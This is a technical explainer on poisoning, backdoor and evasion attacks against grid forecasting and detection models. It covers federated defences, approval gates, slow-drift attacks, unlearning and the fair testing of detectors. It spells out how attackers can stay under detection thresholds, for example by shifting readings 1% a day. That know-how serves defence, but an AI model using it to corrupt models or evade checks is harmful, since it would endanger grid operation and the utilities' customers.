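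These differences also make malicious updates harder to detect. If honest updates range from −2 to 1.1, a malicious update of −2 falls within the normal range. Alhawas and Rassam note that this variety weakens both robust aggregation and the detection of unusual updates.

A utility often has records that can help explain an odd update, such as a register of solar installations. It could add each street's solar capacity to the model as an input, which might bring the honest updates closer together. It could also train separate models for streets with many panels and streets with few, but the smaller groups would be easier to poison, since one malicious gateway supplies 1% of the average in a group of 100 and 25% in a group of four.

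### What the grid experiments tested

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast buildings' electricity use and solar output, with similar buildings grouped together. Poisoned training data raised the shared model's error by up to 131%, so a forecast that is normally 5 kilowatts off could be almost 12 kilowatts off. The damage was greatest in small groups. Carefully chosen changes to the readings consistently did more harm than random ones.

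Backdoors that affected forecasts only at certain hours raised local errors by up to 48% and were especially hard to detect.

Sievers and colleagues tested larger groups, weighted averaging, retraining the shared model on each building's own data, and a combination of all three. These defences greatly reduced the damage and sometimes made the forecasts more accurate than before the attack. Local retraining could explain some of that improvement, because it adapts the model to each building, but it would do little for a building whose own readings are poisoned.

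Their review also covers a 2022 study in which Qureshi and colleagues tested poisoning in federated load forecasting. Even simple manipulations, such as adding noise or reversing signs, substantially reduced accuracy, and a defence based on clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The *PrivEdge* experiment tested poisoning in a model that detects electricity theft. Four of the 20 clients (the devices training the model) were malicious, and training lasted 30 rounds. The model's F1 score without an attack was 0.860.

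| Rule for combining updates | F1 with theft and honest labels swapped | F1 with values rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.856 | 0.833 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| Krum | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The paper concludes that Krum fully protects the model, but its test is weak. Swapping the labels lowered the plain average's score by only 0.004, so there was little damage to prevent. The trimmed mean did worse than the plain average in that attack, although the paper's text describes it as less vulnerable. Krum's results also match the clean reference to three decimal places on all three reported measures in both attacks. This may be because the clean reference used Krum too, in which case the table doesn't show how much the attacks harmed plain averaging.

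Other grid studies call their systems robust without including a malicious participant. Uddin and colleagues trained a false-data detector on a simulated 14-bus network. It reached about 87% accuracy with five clients and almost 90% with ten, compared with 69% for a model trained without collaboration. The attacks were the false readings the detector had to recognize, and every client trained honestly.

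Li and colleagues used 100 clients, and their version with regional servers reached 96.3% accuracy on a 118-bus network. The formula they print gives more weight to clients that are far from the average, although they suggest that their method resists manipulation by giving those clients less. Applied to the five updates above, the formula gives the −8 update half of the total weight and lowers the result from −0.8 to −3.5. Their software may use a different formula, but implementing the printed one would make an attack worse.

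### Hiding updates from the server, and inspecting them

Researchers have shown that an observer can sometimes reconstruct a device's training data from the updates it sends. That data may include household electricity readings, which can show when people are at home. Many federated systems therefore hide individual updates from the server, but this also prevents the server from checking them for poisoning.

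Secure aggregation is one way to do this. Suppose two gateways have updates of 0.9 and 1.0 to send. They share a secret random number, say 37, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 37.9 and −36.0. It can't work out either original update from these, but it can add them to get the correct total of 1.9. With the five updates from the earlier example, the server would learn only that they add up to −4. It could calculate the mean of −0.8, but not the median or the distances that Krum needs.

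The *PrivEdge* design includes both secure aggregation and Krum, but the paper doesn't explain how they would work together. More complex cryptographic methods can compare updates without revealing them, but they may be too demanding for edge devices.

Grouping the gateways is a compromise between hiding individual updates and limiting the influence of malicious ones. A utility could divide 1,000 gateways into 100 groups of ten, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the 100 group averages. The server would never see an individual update, but one malicious gateway can corrupt its whole group's average. An attacker could therefore defeat the median by controlling one gateway in each of 50 groups, which is 5% of all gateways. If the server could see every update, the attacker would need about half.

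Another way to protect privacy is to add random noise to what each device sends. The server can still compare individual updates, but the noise makes honest ones differ more from each other. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) combines such noise with a design meant to withstand malicious or faulty households. But Wang, Tong and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) that noise added for privacy doesn't stop poisoned updates, even when the server also uses Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean.

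They also describe a problem with recovering from an attack. Each training round reveals a little more about a device's data, so these systems limit how many rounds a device can join. If an attack ruins the model after the devices have reached that limit, the server can't simply use them to retrain it.

Noise also reduces accuracy. In *PrivEdge*, the recommended noise level lowered the F1 score from 0.981 to 0.903, and the strongest level tested lowered it to 0.506.

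How much a utility needs to hide depends on which devices compute the updates. An update from a single home's meter could reveal that household's habits, but one that a street gateway computes from the total for 200 homes reveals much less about any of them. A utility can therefore more easily justify inspecting updates from gateways.

### Newer attacks and a newer defence

Attacks published in 2026 still defeat several robust rules. One attack, by Mouri and colleagues, got past eight defences without any communication between the compromised devices.

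*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) clusters the participants' updates, starting from a few participants known to be honest. The server finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and compares the updates only along those directions. It uses the distance between two of the known honest updates to decide how close others must be to join their group. It then tries to recover honest updates that fell just outside the group, and averages the group with equal weights.

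The next table shows their test results on small colour photographs in ten categories, with 20 clients. For each rule, the accuracy under attack is the lowest across three kinds of attack.

| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 5.7% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 9.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 10.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 71.4% | 11.2% |
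| Trust scores (FLTrust) | 80.6% | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

The column without an attack shows how much each defence alone reduces performance. The median lost 20 percentage points and Krum almost 9, probably because both discard so much of what honest clients send. With just two malicious clients, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than the plain average. These attacks kept the false updates close to honest ones, unlike the obvious −8 in the earlier example.

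EnCAgg lost almost nothing, even when 12 of the 20 clients could attack. In a separate test, the attackers knew how the method worked and designed their updates to get past it. Its accuracy was 97.5% with 10% of clients malicious and 94.7% with 60%, while the other rules fell to between 70% and 76% at the higher share. (These figures are higher than those in the table probably because they come from an easier set of images.)

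The method hasn't been tested on grid data, where differences between honest participants may matter more. Suppose the utility knows that the gateways sending 0.9 and 1.1 are honest. The distance between them is 0.2, and with Zhang and colleagues' settings, the server would reject any update more than 0.6 from a known honest one. It would accept values from 0.3 to 1.7 and reject the solar neighbourhood's −2. A utility would therefore need trusted gateways in each kind of neighbourhood, perhaps in locked substations with separate meters to check them against.

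### When to train centrally or locally instead

Federated learning is most useful when the participants can't share their readings. For example, several utilities might each have too few confirmed thefts to train a good theft detector alone, while the law or their contracts prevent them from exchanging customer data. The benefit of training one together could then justify the extra risk, especially if each utility can vouch for its own data.

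If the utility already collects the readings for billing or operations, central training is usually safer. It lets the utility screen the readings before they reach the model, and it sacrifices little privacy because the utility already has the data. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) found that adversarial attacks, a term that can cover both evasion and poisoning, harmed federated models more than centrally trained ones.

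Saving bandwidth is a poor reason to choose federated learning for small models of neighbourhood load. The smaller of the two neural networks in *PrivEdge* takes up 43 kilobytes. Sending a network of that size in each of 30 rounds would use about 240 times as much data as sending the gateway's five-kilobyte window of readings. Federated learning can use less data than sending the readings when devices record many times a second, as phasor measurement units do.

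Purely local training suits a gateway that has enough data of its own and serves a street unlike the others. The solar neighbourhood would get a better midday forecast from a simple model of its own load than from any of the shared values above, and poisoning elsewhere wouldn't affect that model. The main drawback is that the model can't learn about conditions missing from the gateway's own data, such as its first severe heatwave.

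For the 200-home gateway, a utility that already receives the totals could train a model for each type of neighbourhood at the control centre and let the gateway use it to forecast locally. The gateway would keep working if it lost its connection. An intruder there could falsify one street's readings but couldn't send false parameters to the other gateways.

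## Approving, monitoring and restoring retrained models

Some poisoned readings will get past both screening and robust training, so a utility needs to test each retrained model before it controls anything. It also needs a safe way to run the equipment when a model fails the test.

### The gate between training and use

An approval gate is a series of checks that a retrained model has to pass before it replaces the one in service. For the street gateway, the gate could have five steps:

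1. Test the new model on a trusted reference set, a protected collection of verified data.
2. Compare its forecasts with those of the model in service.
3. Compare them with those of a frozen model, which the utility trained on verified data and never updates automatically.
4. Run the new model without control authority for a trial period, while the battery follows the old one.
5. Limit what the new model can command once it is in service.

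The reference set for one street could be 60 past days, about 46 kilobytes of data, whose totals agree with the transformer meter. It should include hot days, cold days and holidays. The gateway's model learns from only one week, so even an unpoisoned model trained in July will forecast January badly, and the test should use reference days from a similar season. Staff also need to add newly verified days as the neighbourhood changes. Nobody at the gateway should be able to write to the set.

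An average score can hide a targeted error. Suppose a clean model is typically 5% off at every hour, and poisoning doubles this to 10% between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. The average error over the day rises only to 5.6%. The approval gate should score the evening separately and check whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

Xu and Teng (2023), in *Task-Aware Machine Unlearning and Its Application in Load Forecasting*, add to the evidence that forecast error is a poor guide to cost. They estimated how removing each of 1,000 training examples would change a forecaster's mean squared error and the cost of running generators on a 14-bus network. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.07. The gate should therefore also replay the battery's schedule on the reference days and count the overloads.

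The trial period can mislead if an intruder is still falsifying readings. Suppose the true evening load is 160 kilowatts and the gateway reports 144. A poisoned model that forecasts 144 appears perfect, while a clean model that forecasts 160 appears 16 kilowatts too high. Scoring both against the transformer meter instead shows that the clean model is accurate and the poisoned one is 16 kilowatts too low.

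A gateway that updates every hour can't give each new model a day's trial, but it can still use most of the gate:

| Step | Gateway that retrains daily | Gateway that updates hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Full test every night | A few reference days each hour, full test every night |
| Model in service | Compare every night | Compare every hour, and also with the version from 24 hours earlier |
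| Frozen model | Compare every night | Compare every hour |
| Trial without control | One day, so the model in service is always a day older | Put one version a day on trial, and let hourly updates correct the approved model by at most 2% |
| Command limits | Always on | Always on |

These tests take little computing for a small linear model, but an intruder who controls the gateway could switch them off. A central server should therefore run the tests and sign the models that pass, and the battery's own controller should enforce the command limits. Staff then need to review only the models that fail. If 1% of unpoisoned models fail each night, a utility with 5,000 gateways has 50 to review.

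### Why small steps add up

Suppose the gate rejects any model whose forecast differs from the previous night's by more than 2%, and an attacker raises the forecast by 1% a day. Every update passes, but the changes compound:

| Day | Change since the day before | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 22.0% |
| 30 | 1% | 34.8% |

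A frozen model provides a fixed reference for comparison. If the gate also rejects any forecast that differs from the frozen model's by more than 10%, the attack fails on day 10. The retrained and frozen models should receive the same inputs, such as 6 p.m. on a weekday at 25 °C, so that a change in the weather isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

The utility should base the limit on how much error the equipment can tolerate. On the street described earlier, a forecast 12.5% too low leaves the battery with no charge, and a forecast falling by 1% a day would reach that level in 14 days. A 10% limit would stop the fall on day 11, when the battery would already be almost empty. A 5% limit would stop it on day 6, when the battery would still get more than half the energy it needs.

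The frozen model stops working as an anchor if the utility replaces it automatically. If the current model took its place every month, an attacker could raise the forecast by 10% each month and more than triple it in a year. Staff should replace the frozen model only when independent evidence shows that the load has really changed.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes a gradual attack on a retrained industrial detector, in which each retraining makes the next false reading look more normal. An automatic drift detector may not solve the problem, because *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that some changes in a data stream escape commonly used drift detectors.

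A more recent design, from *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), combines a moving reference with a fixed one. It checks incoming demand readings partly against those it recently accepted, which lets it adapt to heatwaves and new solar generation, but a slow attack could shift that moving reference too. It repairs rejected readings with the help of a similar stretch of the same customer's clean history, which an attacker can't change by altering today's data. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average, and the best version's F1 score was above 0.91 against both attacks tested. Those attacks altered the live inputs of a forecaster that doesn't retrain, so the scores don't show how well the system would resist months of slow poisoning.

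### Poisoning or a real change?

A frozen model will eventually disagree with an honest new one, because streets change. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns that attacks can resemble natural disturbances to anyone who looks at only one type of data. For a street gateway, three kinds of evidence help to separate them:

| Cause | Transformer meter | Other streets | Timing and origin |
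|---|---|---|---|
| New electric cars | Rises with the gateway's total | Mostly unchanged | Steps of several kilowatts in a few homes, usually in the evening or at night |
| New rooftop solar | Falls with the gateway's total | Mostly unchanged | Only in daylight, and more on sunny days, from homes on the solar register |
| Heatwave | Rises with the gateway's total | Rise too | Follows the temperature and ends with it |
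| False totals at the gateway | Disagrees with the gateway's total | Unchanged, unless someone has altered their gateways too | May follow a login, a software update or a maintenance visit |

Readings from the transformer meter are the strongest evidence, provided they arrive by a separate route. If no such readings are available, staff can read a sample of household meters directly or send someone to measure the feeder.

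A real event may not explain the whole change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can add poisoned data during a genuine shift to stop a model from adapting to it. Suppose a heatwave raises the load by 15% on comparable streets but by only 5% on this one. The weather explains the rise, but the missing ten percentage points need a separate explanation.

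The way the shift responds to the utility's actions can also help distinguish an attack from ordinary change. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that an attacker's changes depend on the model in use, whereas most drift detectors assume that changes in the data are independent of the model. If the utility tightens the gate's limit from 5% to 3% and the daily shift soon settles just below 3%, somebody is probably adjusting it, since a shift caused by new electric cars wouldn't follow the limit.

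When staff can't decide by the next afternoon, it makes sense to accept increases in this street's evening forecast more readily than decreases, because a forecast that is too high only leaves spare energy in the battery. A model that forecasts solar generation would need the opposite rule.

A utility can practise on known cases before it has to judge a real one. The test cases in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) include load surges, sudden losses of solar output and evening ramps as well as falsified measurements, so a detector that flags everything unusual does badly.

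### Which tests can reveal a backdoor

Most of the approval checks won't detect a backdoor. A model backdoored with GridTroj, for example, would probably pass an accuracy test, because its error on clean inputs was close to normal.

| Test | Can it reveal a backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Trusted reference set | Only if the set happens to contain the pattern |
| Comparison with an older model | Only if the test inputs contain the pattern |
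| Trial without control authority | Only if the attacker uses the pattern during the trial |
| Inspecting a linear model's coefficients | Usually, if the model has few inputs |
| Searching a neural network for patterns | Sometimes, but finding nothing proves little |
| Comparing two models while one is in service | Yes, once the pattern appears, if the other model has no backdoor |

Suppose the gateway's linear model has an input that marks maintenance periods and was zero in all the honest data. If its coefficient is −50, changing the input from zero to one lowers the forecast by 50 kilowatts. Testing the model on the reference set can't reveal this effect if the input is always zero there too. A program can find it by calculating how much the forecast could change as each input varies across its permitted range. Staff can then question any large effect that has no physical explanation.

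This doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of one input depends on all the others. Even if each of a day's 96 readings could take only two values, there would be about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations to test. Some defences use clean data to reconstruct a likely pattern from the model, but they can miss kinds of patterns they weren't designed to find.

For a neural network, safeguards that operate after approval are more dependable. If the model in service forecasts 120 kilowatts for the evening and the frozen model forecasts 158, the controller can charge the battery for the higher figure and alert staff. The utility's minimum battery charge limits the damage even if both forecasts are wrong. Neither measure requires anyone to know the pattern.

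### Falling back and rolling back

Recovery starts with a fallback that doesn't use the suspect model. The battery's controller could store 60 kilowatt-hours every afternoon and discharge whenever the transformer meter shows more than 140 kilowatts. This wastes some energy and battery life on mild days, but it depends on only one meter and the transformer's rating.

The utility can then return to a saved model. It should choose one that finished training before the earliest doubtful reading, because the last model to pass the approval checks may already have been trained on some of the false readings. This matters most for a model that starts each night's training from the previous night's parameters, since deleting the false readings doesn't undo their effect on those parameters. A small linear model takes up less than a kilobyte, so a server can easily keep a year of nightly versions and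 a record of the data used to train each one.

Next, staff need to find the false readings. The checks described earlier can narrow down the dates and devices. The method in *Delta-Influence* (2024) can also work backwards from a single test example that the model got wrong to the training samples most responsible for the error.

Retraining may not repair a poisoned model even when the defender has found most of the poison. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call the share found the discovery rate. If it is below 100%, retraining on the remaining data puts the undiscovered poison back into the model. Random wrong labels mainly affect the examples that carry them, but a few leftover backdoor samples can restore the backdoor in full because they all teach the model the same rule. In the 2024 experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the attacker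 had altered only 1% of the training data, and retraining still failed to remove the harm when the defender had found 80% of the altered data.

Removing too much data is therefore safer than removing too little. Suppose someone falsified one full day of the gateway's window and the utility identifies 77 of the 96 false totals. Removing only those 77 would leave 19 false totals, or 3.2% of the remaining data, while removing the whole day would leave none. The utility should also remove that day from any central archive that received it and check which other models have used it.

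### Retraining or removing the data's influence

The standard remedy for a poisoned model is to retrain it from scratch on clean data. The alternative is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

For linear regression, unlearning can be exact. In the eight-point example, the two false readings at (1, 0) changed w from 1 to 2.04/4.04. Subtracting the 2 they added to the bottom sum restores w to 1 without using the other readings. Xu and Teng confirmed that the equivalent calculation for a linear load forecaster gives the same parameters as retraining. For neural networks, they applied unlearning only to the last layer, which works if the earlier layers learned from trustworthy data.

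They also found that removing 20% of the training data raised generator costs on the test network by as much as 20%. To counter this, they give more weight to the most useful remaining examples, but the resulting model no longer matches one retrained on the remaining data in the ordinary way.

The evidence for unlearning poison in whole neural networks is discouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on image and text models. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining.

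The simplest method, further training on the clean data, repaired most of the general damage. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy had fallen to 69.6%. Further training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. But the method usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, even when overall accuracy looked good. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, and in directions that clean data barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

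Newer methods work better than older ones when the defender has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and colleagues add new neurons to a network, steer the effect of the corrupted data into them and then switch them off. Their method performed well when anywhere from 10% to 100% of the corrupted data had been found, for both random errors and backdoors. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also reports better results than earlier methods when 10% had been found. Schoepf and colleagues tested their method on small images, so a utility would need to repeat the tests on load data.

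The closest comparison from power grids involves honest data. In *What Graph Unlearning Cannot Erase*, Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) trained neural networks to locate attacks on electric-car charging stations, then removed the charging data of stations whose operators had withdrawn it. The table gives results for one such station on a 34-bus feeder, including F1 scores for locating attacks there from the remaining voltage data.

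| Method | F1 score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.832 | 54 seconds |
| Further training, 100 passes over the data | 0.831 | 15 seconds |
| Estimating the removed data's influence | 0.588 | 10 seconds |

On a 123-bus feeder, 100 passes of further training came close to the result of full retraining in 23% of the time. When every station withdrew its data, further training saved little because it needed almost as many passes as retraining. Full retraining took less than ten minutes even on the largest feeder, which had 4,876 buses, so a utility has little reason to accept an approximate result after an attack.

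Unlearning also doesn't guarantee safe operation. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studied poisoned labels in controllers for car chargers and solar inverters. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, it found that statistical unlearning alone did not restore physically safe operation. An unlearned model should therefore go through every check in the gate, including the replay of its decisions.

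Removal is more attractive for federated models, because retraining one requires many gateways to take part again. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a short history of the malicious devices' updates and uses it to reverse their effect. On three standard datasets, the method restored models about as well as retraining did, in far fewer rounds. But malicious devices that the utility hasn't found can still take part in the recovery and disrupt it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes such an attack and two methods designed to resist it.

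The utility should retrain the street gateway's linear model from scratch, because retraining it on 672 totals takes well under a second.

### An incident at one gateway

Suppose the street's true evening load is 160 kilowatts every day. An intruder at the gateway lowers the 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. totals by 1% on the first day and by a further 1% each day after. The model averages the last seven evenings, so its forecast at first falls more slowly than the reported totals. The gate allows a change of up to 2% from the previous night and up to 5% from the frozen model.

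| Night | Change from the night before | Difference from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| 3 | −0.4% | −0.9% |
| 6 | −0.9% | −3.0% |
| 8 | −1.0% | −4.9% |
| 9 | −1.0% | −5.8% |

On the ninth evening, the forecast is so low that the controller applies the minimum charge of 40 kilowatt-hours. The battery runs out at 7 p.m. and the transformer is 14% above its limit for an hour. That night the gate rejects the new model. The model in service is almost as wrong, so the controller switches to the fixed 60-kilowatt-hour charge.

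In the morning, an engineer finds that the gateway reported 146 kilowatts the previous evening, while the transformer meter showed 160 after allowing for losses. The daily energy-balance check missed the gap because its alarm was set at 2 kilowatts, and 14 kilowatts for three hours averages only 1.7 over the day. Load on the neighbouring streets hasn't fallen. The household meters' running totals add up to 210 kilowatt-hours more than the gateway's totals for the nine days, so someone must have changed the data after they left the homes. The gateway's access log shows a login from a contractor's account the day before the shift began.

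The utility copies the gateway's memory and logs as evidence, reinstalls its software and replaces its keys and passwords. The utility also checks whether it must report the incident. It discards all the gateway's totals from the nine days, including the daytime ones that look normal, and rebuilds them from readings stored in the household meters. A separate computer retrains the model on the rebuilt week. The retrained model's forecast is within 1% of the frozen model's. The model also passes the other tests, so the utility lets it control the battery again after a two-day trial.

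If the transformer meter had also shown 146 kilowatts, the fall would probably have been real. The engineer would have looked for a cause, such as new solar panels or a few empty homes, before approving the new model and replacing the frozen one.

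## Testing whether a defence works

Before relying on a defence, a utility needs to know how much harm it prevents, how often it raises false alarms and how much it reduces the model's performance when nobody is attacking. A single published score rarely covers all three, and the test setup can affect that score more than the choice of model does.

### Setting up a fair test

A test should start by stating what the attacker can do and what they want. For the neighbourhood gateway, this could be the intruder who can falsify new totals but can't rewrite stored ones, and who wants a low evening forecast. The testers replay a long stretch of verified readings, alter some of them as this attacker would, and retrain the model every night as the gateway would. They then score its forecasts against clean readings.

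The test should cover one, two and three false days in the gateway's window, or poisoning rates of 14%, 29% and 43%, because a defence can fail suddenly, as trimming did when the eight-point example gained a third false reading. It should also include a rate of zero, to show how much the defence worsens performance in normal use. Each rate needs many runs with different false days, because even a defence that stops all 50 simulated attacks could have a true failure rate as high as 6%.

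The attacker in the test should know about the defence. Suppose a check rejects any total that is more than 12 kilowatts from the transformer meter's reading. It catches every false total that is 40 kilowatts too low and none that are 11 kilowatts too low, so its detection rate depends on whether the attacker knows the limit. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence and, where possible, has full knowledge of it. Hoque and colleagues studied evasion on a simulated 14-bus network, where their detector caught only 26% of false readings that a search program had designed to get past it. Training the detector on similar examples raised this to 53%.

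The testers should also divide the data by time and by site. They could choose the defence's settings using two years of data from 150 streets, then test the defence on the third year and on 50 other streets. Some of those streets should have many solar panels, since a defence tuned on ordinary streets may reject the readings from solar-heavy streets.

Finally, testers should run the defence on the gateway's own board while the board is collecting readings, and measure how much time, memory and energy the defence uses. In their August 2026 review of 50 studies, Alsaidlani and colleagues found almost no measurements of how defences run on edge devices, and none tied to a specific class of hardware.

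### Why 99% accuracy can be useless

Suppose a utility has 1,000 days of gateway data and an attacker has poisoned ten of them. One detection program never raises an alarm. Another flags nine of the poisoned days but also 20 clean ones.

| Measure | Never raises an alarm | Catches nine of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.0% |
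| Share of alarms that are correct | No alarms | 31% |

The useless program scores higher on accuracy because almost all the days are not poisoned. The second program's alarms also become less reliable as attacks become rarer. If only one day in 1,000 were poisoned, about 4% of its alarms would be correct, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

This problem is hard to see in many test sets because they contain a far higher share of attacks than a utility would see. For *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) recorded attacks on a laboratory grid with a real solar inverter, a battery and controllable loads. About 60% of their 12,562 one-second samples came from attacks. A program that flags every sample as an attack would get an F1 score of 0.75 on this data.

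| Detector | Attack samples flagged | Honest samples flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Histogram of normal values | 100% | 64% | 0.83 |
| Model of the physical process | 52% | 11% | 0.65 |

The detector with the lowest F1 score is probably the most useful of the three, but it would still be unusable as an alarm on single readings, because if one reading in 1,000 were false, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct. Sen and colleagues also tested five detectors trained on labelled attacks. Four flagged honest samples more often than attacks, yet their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.77.

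### Counting alarms

A detection rate means little unless the researchers say what they counted. The detector in *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* raised an alarm during every simulated attack, on average within 19 time steps, but flagged only 22.4% of the time steps under attack. For an operator who needs a warning, catching every attack matters more than flagging every time step. For training data, which matters more depends on what the utility does after an alarm. If it removes only the flagged readings, more than three-quarters of the false ones stay in the training set. If staff quarantine the whole day's data after one alarm, they remove most of the false readings. A test should therefore copy the utility's actual response to an alarm.

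False-alarm rates are easier to judge as the average time between false alarms. The same detector's false-alarm rate of 2.3% would mean a false alarm about every 11 hours at each gateway if it were applied to 15-minute totals. In 2022, *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* used one false alarm in six months as an example of a low rate. To match that, a gateway could wrongly flag only one total in about 17,500, and a utility with 5,000 gateways would still get about 27 false alarms a day.

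A utility can also start from the number of alarms its staff can handle. *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks in Dynamic Linear Regression* (2018) derives a threshold that keeps the average time between false alarms at or above a chosen minimum, and an upper limit on the expected delay in detecting an attack.

### Measuring the harm from undetected attacks

In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed comparing detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without setting off an alarm (*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*). The comparison is fair only if the detectors raise false alarms equally often, since any detector can limit damage by flagging almost everything. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector and stays just below its threshold. Their detector easily caught the random attacks they tried on a water-treatment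 testbed, but the 100% detection rate this would have given it would not have shown how much damage a careful attacker could do.

Urbina and colleagues found that tests which add up residuals over time limit the damage better than tests which check each reading separately. One such test adds each residual to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance for normal error, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Suppose the allowance is 4 kilowatts and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 20. A steady residual of 6 adds 2 each time and sets off the alarm at the eleventh reading, while a test that flags only single residuals above 12 would never detect it.

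Newer work on false data injection also measures harm. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) sets its detection threshold so that 95% of untampered readings pass, then measures how far each attack moves the estimated state of the grid. An undetected attack that barely moves this estimate therefore doesn't count as a success.

These measures were designed for false live data. For poisoning, the harm to measure is the change in the trained model's forecasts and in the decisions based on them. Suppose the gateway has two checks against the transformer meter, and each raises one false alarm a month. One rejects single totals that are more than 12 kilowatts off. The other rejects a day if its average is more than 2 kilowatts off. The table shows how far an attacker who knows the limits could lower the readings:

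| Check | Largest undetected change, whole day | Largest undetected change, 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. only |
|---|---|---|
| Single totals | 12 kW | 12 kW |
| Daily average | 2 kW | 16 kW |
| Both | 2 kW | 12 kW |

The daily check looks six times better if the testers measure only the average forecast. But it accepts evening readings that are 16 kilowatts too low. After a week of these readings, the evening forecast would be 10% too low, the same error that emptied the street's battery too soon in the earlier example. Using both checks gives the best protection, but together they can raise up to two false alarms a month, so a fair comparison would have to loosen their limits slightly.

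The runs without poisoning show how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean data. The reduction can be large, and with the federated median rule it was 20 percentage points. Testers should score hot days and holidays separately, since accuracy can fall on those days without changing the average much.

### When test data leak into training

A test is too easy if the model was trained on data very close to the test data, a problem called leakage. If researchers shuffle a gateway's readings before splitting them, the total for 6:00 p.m. may go into the training set and the almost identical total for 6:15 into the test set. The model can then score well on the 6:15 total by memorising the one for 6:00.

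Hoque and colleagues measured this effect in a study that used several testbeds to examine the detection of attacks on smart grids in general. It did not test poisoning. For one experiment they used public recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements, which they cut into 1,529 half-second windows. Their detector had to tell normal operation from five kinds of attack. They kept the detector the same and divided the data in four ways:

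| How they divided the data | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Kept blocks of consecutive windows together | 0.93 |
| Trained on earlier data and tested on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Trained on the first 75% and tested on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping neighbouring windows together removed the leakage and lowered the score by 0.03. The larger drops came from changes in the data over time, even though each recording lasted only minutes. A gateway's data also change with the seasons, so a few weeks of testing could miss much of this effect.

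The way the data was divided affected the score more than the choice of model did. Moving from shuffled data to the eight forward tests lowered the scores of the five model types by 0.05 to 0.12. In the forward tests, the best four types scored within 0.03 of each other. The model that used several consecutive windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest fall, to 0.87.

Even with the data divided by time, the detector may have learned to recognize the recording session rather than the attack, because each kind of attack was recorded in a separate session. Its two most important inputs were the number of network packets and their total size, which could reflect how busy the network was that day. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat even the lower scores as an upper limit.

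Arp and colleagues tested a malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96% of the malware, partly by checking whether an app contained Google Play's web address. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 85%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A poisoning test has the same weakness if the honest readings come from real meters and the false ones from a simulator, because a detector can learn to recognize the simulator.

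Such problems are common even in good research. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. In 73% of the papers, the researchers trained their models at least partly with information that would not have been available in practice. This mistake includes choosing an alarm threshold after looking at the test results.

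### Attacks the detector could not observe

Better testing can also show that a detector lacks the information it needs. On a simulated 14-bus network, Hoque and colleagues tested one type of detector with three different sets of inputs, tuning each version to raise false alarms on about 6% of honest data.

| Information available | Unusual network messages | Values changed without regard to physics | False values consistent with the physics |
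|---|---|---|---|
| Network messages | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| State-estimation residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The figures are detection rates, so 6% is no better than raising alarms at random. Combining the inputs helped with the first two kinds of attack but not the third, because false readings of the form Hc leave no trace in either input. A more powerful model using the same inputs would also miss them. The distance test described earlier detects many of these attacks because it uses different information.

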